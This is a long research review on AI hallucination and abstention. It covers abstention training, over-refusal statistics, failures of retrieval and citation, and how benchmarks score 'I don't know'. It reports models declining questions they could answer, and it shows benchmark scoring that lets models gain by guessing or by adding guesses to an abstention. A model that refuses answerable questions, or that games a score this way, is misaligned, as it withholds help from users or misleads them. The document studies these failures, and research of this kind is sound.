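If developers could find the training examples that make a model abstain or guess, they could change those and leave the rest alone. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how a slightly larger weight on one example would change the trained model:

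influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f measures how probable the model makes suitable abstentions on 300 test questions, and L(z) is the training loss on example z. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. A positive score means that giving the example more weight in training should make abstention more likely.

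In one example with a strongly negative score, the question is whether two pieces of music, "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala", are similar "or not something you know", and the training answer is a vague comparison. A strongly positive example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional.

The researchers selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, then retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting worked much better. Replacing the answers with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing them with definite answers made them abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

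The scores therefore seem useful for choosing which answers to rewrite, but they don't establish which examples caused the behaviour. If an example had been an important cause, deleting it should have had a clearer effect.

A developer would probably gain most from finding training examples that answer a question with no good answer, and rewriting those answers as abstentions. The examples that the model represented as most unanswerable were not always the best ones to rewrite, because many already had an abstention as their answer.

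Abstention rose most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds used to calculate the scores, and much less on subjective or incomplete questions. Training on one kind of unanswerable question may therefore not teach a model to abstain on the others. But Itai and colleagues found that adding the internal direction for one kind of abstention also affected the others, so some spill-over is possible.

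### Declining too much

Models trained to say they do not know often decline questions they could answer. Cheng and colleagues' Llama model, trained on labels based on its own answers, declined about 43% of the questions it had previously answered correctly all ten times. The strict labelling probably contributed, because a question the model got right nine times out of ten was still labelled "I don't know". A looser standard led to more correct answers but a lower truthful rate.

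They also tried preference optimisation, ranking the right answer above an abstention for known questions and an abstention above a wrong answer for unknown ones. On trivia, right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% and correct abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%, which raised the truthful rate from 74.8% to 77.9%. On Natural Questions, the truthful rate fell from 69.9% to 66.5%. Part of the gain on trivia therefore came from making the model answer more often on all questions.

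Zhu and colleagues tried to fix the training labels with a method called CRaFT. It first drops the "I don't know" examples for questions the model is starting to answer correctly. From the rest, it keeps the questions the model answers correctly with the most certainty and those it answers wrongly with the least certainty, so that similar questions are less likely to have opposite targets.

CRaFT was proposed as a remedy for over-abstention, but it produced fewer right answers than an R-Tuning-style baseline in seven of eight comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, right answers fell from 63.9% with the baseline to 53.3% with CRaFT, while wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%. This may be worthwhile where errors do serious harm.

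### Learning the words without the judgement

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" regardless of what it knows. One way to check for this is to see whether the answers it still gives are more accurate than before. Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know", fine-tuned Granite on them, and then used reinforcement learning with r = 0. The model declined 73% of the medical questions and got 48% of the rest right. It had been right 47% of the time before training, so it did about as well as if it had declined questions at random.

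Without the random examples, the same reward led to 15 right answers out of 21 (71%). The sample is small, but it suggests that the random labels taught the model a habit that reinforcement learning did not correct.

Another check is the refusal gap, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines minus the share of answerable ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues report it for several ways of preserving or restoring abstention in the Llama model they had fine-tuned on HotpotQA. These results are for questions about real and made-up concepts:

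| Method | F1 score | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35.5% | 13.8 points |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the fine-tuning | 67.0% | 1.4 points |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples afterwards | 68.3% | 8.9 points |
| Preference training afterwards (ORPO) | 70.0% | 24.0 points |
| Restoring neurons | 71.9% | 35.8 points |

The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are correct. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything gets 100% on the first and 50% on the second, for an F1 of 66.7%. The model with mixed training scored almost exactly 66.7%.

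The same model still got 29.2% of the HotpotQA questions right, compared with 30.7% when trained without the "I don't know" examples. It had probably learned to answer questions that looked like those in its new task and decline the rest.

Preference training and restoring neurons did much better on the refusal gap, but neither solved over-abstention. If the set is evenly split, the figures for restoring neurons imply that the model declined about 82% of the unanswerable questions and 46% of the answerable ones.

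## Does retrieval stop fabrication?

Retrieval reduces fabrication, especially on well-documented subjects, but doesn't stop it. A model trained to abstain withholds an answer when it lacks the facts, while retrieval is meant to supply them. But the search may not find them, and the model can misstate what the search does find.

### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks how many food allergens US labels have to declare. A typical system answers in six steps, and each can go wrong:

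1. Software, or the model itself, turns the question into a search query. If the query leaves out "US", the results may cover another country's rules.
2. A search program looks for matching documents. The answer may be missing or spread over several of them. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the server used in "Project X". The project's documents may contain only a server ID, so the system would need a second search for that ID.
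3. Software selects the most relevant passages. It may keep a paragraph about allergies and drop the table that lists the allergens.
4. Software puts the passages and the question into the prompt. More text is not always better, because irrelevant passages make answers worse, as Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, point out.
5. The model generates an answer. It may misread the passages, or fill a gap in them with a guess.
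6. The model cites its sources. A cited source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim.

A bad search leaves the prompt without information the model needs, and the model fabricates if it fills that gap instead of abstaining. A false citation then makes the fabrication look as if somebody had checked it.

### Passages that lack the answer

A passage can be highly relevant and still not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is on topic but doesn't identify the laboratory.

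*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the Google study behind that article, defines context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

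The definition doesn't require the right answer, so software can apply it while a user is waiting. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 115 difficult combinations of question and context, and it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. They then looked at how models answered the same questions, using the human labels:

| Model | Sufficient: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: right / abstained / wrong |
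|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3% | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7% | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2% | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4% | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6% |

Every model gave some wrong answers even when the passages were sufficient, so better search alone would not have eliminated errors. The models date from 2024, and the differences between them are uncertain because the groups are small (63 and 52 questions).

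On larger datasets, adding passages made the models abstain less often. The abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident, but they didn't test this explanation.

Less abstention can be an improvement. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without documents comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers may change over time, so declining was reasonable. The paper's accuracy figures imply that Gemini answered about 78% of these questions correctly once it had documents.

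### Gemma's rise from 10% to 66% wrong

Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no context and 66.1% when it had insufficient context.

The 10.2% error rate covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the passages were insufficient, and these may be harder. But a difference in difficulty can't explain most of the rise. The figures match MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts. In the study's sample of 500, the passages were insufficient for 277 questions, and 183 wrong answers out of 277 is 66.1%. The 10.2% without passages is 51 wrong answers out of 500. Even if all 51 had been among those 277 questions, the error rate on them would have been only 18.4%, so insufficient passages raised it by at least 47 percentage points.

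A rise this large is not typical, however. On the human-labelled questions, Gemma was wrong only 34.6% of the time with insufficient context. With retrieval, Mistral 7B's wrong answers on MuSiQue fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4% of all questions, and its right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%.

Mistral was already guessing on most questions without passages, so adding them could hardly make it guess more. Gemma gave few wrong answers without passages, probably because it abstained on most of this difficult set. Retrieval is riskiest for a model like Gemma, which tends to abstain when it has no documents but answer when it has the wrong ones.

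Giving a model passages may also make it harder for the model to recognise an unanswerable question. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well a model's internal lean towards answering separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The separation was worst in Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions come with deliberately misleading passages. But the best separation, in Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue with a document removed, was also on a set with retrieved text, so the difficulty depends on the model and on what is missing.

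### Flawed and contradictory documents

Documents can be unusable in other ways too. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text. They then had language models introduce six kinds of flaw into the questions or passages:

- ambiguity, such as "bat" with no indication of whether it is the animal or the sports equipment
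- contradiction, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million
- missing information, such as a chief executive's name
- a false premise, such as a question about a company's nonexistent Mars division
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question is about a city's average income
- a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful, given only their dimensions

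A competent model should still answer if the flaw is mild and abstain if it is medium or severe. Claude 4 Sonnet did best with one document, with a "refusal accuracy" of 73.0%. With several documents it scored only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved scores.

These scores understate how often the models abstained, because each model had to give a code for its reason and an abstention with the wrong code counted as an error. With one document, GPT-4o failed to abstain in 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time. It also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions all had a mild flaw, so it would probably decline fewer questions with ordinary passages.

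Asking these models for their confidence would not have helped much. They gave the highest possible confidence for more than 73% of their responses, but their accuracy was between 40% and 69%.

Newer models do well when a document lacks the figure they are asked for. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* used 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a metric missing from a long document. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Contradictory documents, however, give the model an answer it can copy, and in Hintsanen's test GPT-4o usually picked one side.

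### Real sources that don't support the claim

Checking a citation requires reading the source, so the automated judge in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) finds each source a model cites and reads its full text, including PDFs. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims. The test has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation.

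The judge counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or does not support the claim. In the paper's example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks them for nonexistent packages, functions and arguments, and fails the whole response if it finds one.

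To limit costs, the main results use 500 of the 950 questions. The table gives hallucination rates with web search off and on:

| Model | Search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
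| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* and the paper's introduction put the two models with search at about 30%, but the paper's detailed results give 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

Search halved Opus 4.5's average fabrication rate, but the model did slightly worse on programming with search, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

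Search was much better at preventing bad references than at preventing unsupported claims. On the research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Fan and colleagues think the difference between the two models comes partly from their choice of sources. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, and GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that finds a paper's title and abstract but can't read the rest can cite it correctly and still invent its details. Some of these errors therefore come from limitations of the search tools, which developers can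 fix without changing the model.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with the human consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of decisions about content, where two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. These mistakes are far too few to explain the difference between 6% and 50%, but they mean that small differences between models tell us little.

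Errors also carry over between turns, because the model receives its own earlier answers as part of the prompt. On the tasks with citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on, and 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. On programming tasks, hallucination rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, the models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains some trace of an obscure item, which makes the model more likely to guess. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can override the default of not answering. Models may therefore be least likely to abstain on obscure real subjects, where a search is most useful.

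### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes Casetext on "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis on "hallucination-free" legal citations. In the paper's preregistered audit, one LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often, so retrieval helped, but not nearly as much as the companies claimed.

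The tools have probably changed since 2024. HalluHard partly updates the audit, since 200 of its 250 legal questions come from it. With web search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking had hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6% on the legal questions. These rates don't show a lack of progress, because HalluHard counts individual claims and tests general-purpose models instead of specialised legal tools. But a lawyer who uses a chatbot with web search still needs to read the cited cases.

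### Where retrieval helps most

The results are far better for simple questions on well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the highest score possible given that about 3% of the test's entries are faulty.

Retrieval also reduces errors in longer answers. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies, OpenAI measured an error rate for gpt-5-thinking of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. The highest rate for any model in these comparisons was 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it, so weaker models seem to gain the most.

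Error rates in real use fall between those on these tests and those on HalluHard. On a sample of actual ChatGPT prompts with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For the older model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%.

The gap between an error rate of 1% and one above 30% comes largely from differences in the questions. Half of HalluHard's research questions are based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and many answers require details found only in the full text. A search engine can easily find a famous person's birthday because many pages repeat it, but a model is also most likely to have learned such facts in pretraining. Retrieval therefore tends to be most reliable on the questions that a model is most likely to answer correctly without it. The exception is recent facts, which can be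 on thousands of pages but missing from the model's weights.

### Faithful answers that are false

An answer is faithful if the documents support it, but a faithful answer can still be false. Rashtchian and Juan's example of a sufficient passage answers the question about room 404 by naming CERN, the particle physics laboratory where the web began. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web there, has dismissed the story as a myth, so a system that answers "CERN" is wrong even though the passage supports its answer.

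Neither a sufficiency check nor a citation check would catch this error. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a passage as sufficient even if its answer is wrong, because software has no correct answer to compare it with when a real user asks a question. A citation check would find no fault, since the passage does support the claim. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits that repeated false reports from news sites had the same problem.

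A true answer can also be unfaithful. US law added sesame to the list of major food allergens in 2023, bringing the total to nine. If the search returns an older page, the faithful answer is eight. A model that answers "nine" from its weights but cites the old page is right, yet HalluHard would count the claim as hallucinated. HalluHard's rates therefore measure how often the cited source fails to support a claim, not how often the claim is false.

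Whether it matters more that an answer is faithful to its sources or that it is true depends on the use. Somebody who asks what a contract requires needs an answer that matches the contract, even if the contract contains a factual mistake. When somebody with a sesame allergy asks about a food, the answer has to be true, so the system also has to check how old and how reliable its sources are.

### Combining retrieval with abstention

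Wei and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG make it possible to separate the effects of retrieval and abstention training. The training used their three-way reward, and the last column is the share of the model's answers that were wrong:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 52.6% |
| Documents only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47.1% |
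| Training only | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 29.6% |
| Both | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

Documents alone led to more right answers but hardly fewer wrong ones, because the model also abstained half as often. Combining documents with training gave the most right answers and the lowest selective risk. It also gave slightly more wrong answers than training alone, which a developer might still prefer if any error would be very harmful.

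How a model is trained affects whether it abstains. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with passages, replacing the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". When they chose the 400 from questions with insufficient passages, abstention fell from 11.8% of test questions before fine-tuning to 2.2% after, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples all had definite answers, and fine-tuning on definite answers alone eliminated abstention.

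A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and block every answer when the passages are insufficient. This would lose many correct answers, because leading models were right 35–62% of the time in such cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the passages supplied part of the answer and the model had learned the rest in training.

Joren and colleagues used logistic regression to predict wrong answers from the model's own confidence and a sufficiency label, which records whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. On HotpotQA, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, adding the label raised the accuracy of its answers by more than 5 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. Gemma gained more than 10 points when it answered only a small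 share of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the label did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the model was wrong so often even with good passages.

A system can also search again before it abstains. Google Research's newer design keeps searching until it has sufficient context, which would let it look up the server ID in the Project X example. The system then abstains as a last resort, when the documents don't contain the answer, rather than after one poorly worded query.

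## How should a test score an abstention?

Abstention training and retrieval both change how many questions a model gets right, gets wrong and declines. How a test combines those three numbers determines whether the changes appear to be an improvement. Accuracy gives no credit for declining, so it rewards guessing, but other scoring methods have weaknesses too.

### Seven measures of the same answers

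Suppose a model faces N questions, gets C right and W wrong, and abstains on A. The table applies seven measures to two models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA, and to an imaginary system that always abstains:

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| Error rate | W/N | 75% | 26% | 0% |
| Abstention rate | A/N | 1% | 52% | 100% |
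| Accuracy on attempted questions | C/(C + W) | 24.2% | 45.8% | undefined |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W)/N | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| AA hallucination rate | W/(N − C) | 98.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| F1 score | 2C/(N + C + W) | 24.1% | 29.7% | 0% |

The older model, o4-mini, leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points on accuracy but does worse on the error rate and all four combined measures. If each wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L, so the newer model scores higher once L exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer the newer model.

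When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison, both models got fewer questions right, but every measure still favoured the same model as before.

Most of these measures are easy to exploit. A system can get a perfect error rate by never answering, and 100% accuracy on attempted questions by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. The net score is less exploitable, but a system that always abstains still scores 0, which beats both models in the table. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use the net score as the main result of a 6,000-question test from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. They admit that a system that declined every question would have come fourth among their 36 models.

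None of the 36 came close to always abstaining; the highest abstention rate was 58%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point. On SimpleQA, this would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of 9 and o4-mini −13.5, so always abstaining would still beat o4-mini but no longer beat gpt-5-thinking-mini. Answering would also raise the expected score at any confidence above 33%, instead of above 50%.

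The F1 score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. (It is not the F1 score for abstentions that Shi, Wang and colleagues used.) It can reward guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. One further attempt with probability p of being right adds 2p to the score's numerator, on average, and 1 to its denominator, which raises the score whenever p is more than half of the current F1. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its cleaned-up version of the test. At that level, a guess with a 28% chance of being right improves the score on average.

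Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error next to accuracy, but calibration error is not a substitute for scoring abstentions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give a wrong answer every time, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

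In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, and an AA hallucination rate of 86%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, including abstentions, rather than among all responses. Since 43% of GPT-5.5's responses were not correct, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (0.43 × 0.86).

The figures come from *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, which gives the two rates for slightly different reasoning settings. They fit together anyway, since 57 − 37 is 20, the net score in the same article. The article also has the net scores and AA hallucination rates of two competitors, from which one can work out the rest:

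| Model | AA hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 46% | 20% | 35% | 26 |

Gemini and Claude were wrong about equally often, but Gemini's AA hallucination rate is 14 points higher. Much of this gap exists because the rate divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right, and Gemini got more right. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100%.

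The AA hallucination rate is useful because it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. This is closer to a tendency to fabricate than the plain error rate, which also depends on how much the model has learned. But the error rate or the accuracy on attempted questions is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to rely on a model's answers.

The AA hallucination rate also depends on the instructions in the prompt. In Kalai and colleagues' rerun, GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA imply a rate of 25% with the plain question and 98% when the model was told never to abstain. Jackson and colleagues tell each model in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't say how much better.

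### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. They call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how errors and abstentions are scored. In their version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t. With t = 0.75, they tell the model in the prompt to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. With t = 0, they tell it to make its best guess.

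This is the usual error penalty on a different scale. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3. The conversion is easy to get wrong. Moon notes that OpenAI's preprint paired the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

To find out whether open rubrics would change what developers choose, Kalai and colleagues used the remedy that accuracy-based grading discourages, in which a model answers twice and the system gives the first answer only if the model judges the two to be consistent. They tested this mitigation on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four frontier models. The table shows points per 100 questions, without and then with the mitigation. Accuracy carries no penalty for errors, and the net score has a penalty of 1:

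| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Under ordinary grading, the mitigation reduced wrong answers more than right ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the error rate, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. With the rule stated, the mitigation raised all the scores, including accuracy.

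Two details make the result less striking. The mitigation also raised the net score when the prompt did not mention a penalty, so deducting points for errors would be enough to make it attractive. And the gain in accuracy under a stated rule came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Kalai and colleagues would say that this is why the rule should be stated, since a system can only adapt to a penalty it has been given, but the same mitigation still did not help in every column.

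Stating the scoring rule also gives a fairer comparison of what models have learned. Claude trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on accuracy when the prompt didn't state the rule, and by 4 when it told both models to guess. Without the rule, Claude had declined about a third of the questions, some of which it could answer correctly.

The models did much worse at higher stakes. These are their scores per 100 questions with the penalty stated and no mitigation, as Moon quotes them:

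| Model | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | −31 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 | −101 |

Always abstaining would have scored 0. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident, but judging by the scores, at most 75% of Gemini's answers and 80% of Claude's were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, though not nearly enough. The mitigation improved the scores at these penalties too.

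### Whether models follow the stated rule

A model that abstains more under an open rubric may be reacting to the word "abstain" rather than to the stated confidence threshold. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase slightly reduced abstention.

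The wording of the instruction affected the abstention rate far more than the threshold did. Other wordings of the same 75% rule produced abstention rates from 10% to 35%, and a line that allowed "I don't know" without a threshold produced 55%.

Some decisions were also inconsistent. On 40% of the questions, one version of OLMo 3 declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. This would be unjustified if the model's estimate of its chance of being right stayed the same, although the stated threshold might have changed that estimate. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

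Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of the questions at 50%, but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. But both versions largely stopped abstaining when asked to reply in a few words, answering more than 90% of the questions at a threshold of 75%.

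These models are small, and the four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the threshold. Still, a high abstention rate under an open rubric is weak evidence that a model's decisions depend on the stakes. Moon recommends also reporting whether those decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model answers.

### Unstated stakes and hedged answers

People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still guess when asked an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary questions are more realistic. They suggest that tests without a stated rule could use penalties suited to each question, which would measure whether a model can judge for itself how harmful an error would be. But somebody would have to put a number on each harm. OpenAI's guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes,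 with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

Their main defence of open rubrics compares models with students, who guess in exams but are more careful elsewhere because they can tell the two situations apart. Under accuracy-based tests with no stated rule, models are "always in exam mode". This is a good argument for stating the rule in tests that reward guessing. It doesn't show that a model will be careful when nobody states a rule, and the SimpleQA experiment did not measure that. A developer could partly get around the problem by putting a threshold in the product's instructions, if the model follows it.

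Kalai and colleagues want open-rubric versions of the main benchmarks. Leaving those benchmarks alone and adding more tests for fabrication would be simpler, but OpenAI says such tests already exist and have little effect next to hundreds of accuracy-based ones.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for a hedged answer. One example reply in Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions is about who first proposed a famous thought experiment in philosophy. It admits ignorance, then suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the instructions grade the reply as not attempted. A model can therefore add guesses to "I don't know" without lowering its score, even though a user may remember the wrong name.

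Kalai and colleagues say they kept the three categories simple and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". OpenAI recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. However, it is hard to decide how much doubt a phrase conveys. A test could avoid this problem by requiring a numerical confidence and scoring it with a formula like the one Damani and colleagues used in training, but it would not measure how the model expresses uncertainty in words.

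### Errors by automated graders

SimpleQA uses questions with short answers because they are easier to grade. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), leaves open whether good results on such questions carry over to long answers. Even short questions often get long replies, which another language model has to grade.

To find replies that confuse the grader, Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times and read those with the most disagreement. Some were nearly right, such as 180 stars per hour where the answer key has 200. Others were hard to classify as attempts. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number, while the key has seven years. If the key is right, the reply is false, but it also declines to give a number, so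 neither "wrong" nor "not attempted" fits well, and the choice between them changes the net score by a full point.

Grading instructions can contradict themselves too. The AA-Omniscience instructions require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, yet one example accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Another accepts "100.2 million" where the key has 100 million, but a third marks "28.1 million" only partly right where the key has 28. Partly right answers add nothing to the net score, so a model that tends to give extra digits could lose points.

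Graders that search for keywords detect abstentions less accurately than language models do. Moon tested one of each on 240 replies that people had labelled with help from a Claude model. The language model agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time. The keyword rule, which looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence, agreed 83.8% of the time and missed abstentions that came later in a reply. For one reasoning model, the language model counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the keyword rule counted 1%, a larger difference than many remedies produce.

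Long answers give a grader more chances to miss an error. Kalai and colleagues mention that language models sometimes grade long, incorrect solutions as correct, even in mathematics. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examined three medical benchmarks that grade answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. When the researchers inserted clinically meaningful errors into answers, the score most often stayed the same on all three benchmarks, and sometimes it rose. Such tests give a model little incentive to leave out a doubtful detail.

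### Flawed questions

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The task is to find how many he brought, but the answer key has nine. Another problem is to work out how far a frog jumped, but the text has a grasshopper jumping "2 inches farther than the grasshopper". The only sensible response is to point out the mistake, but a model that does so gets no credit because the answer key has 11 inches.

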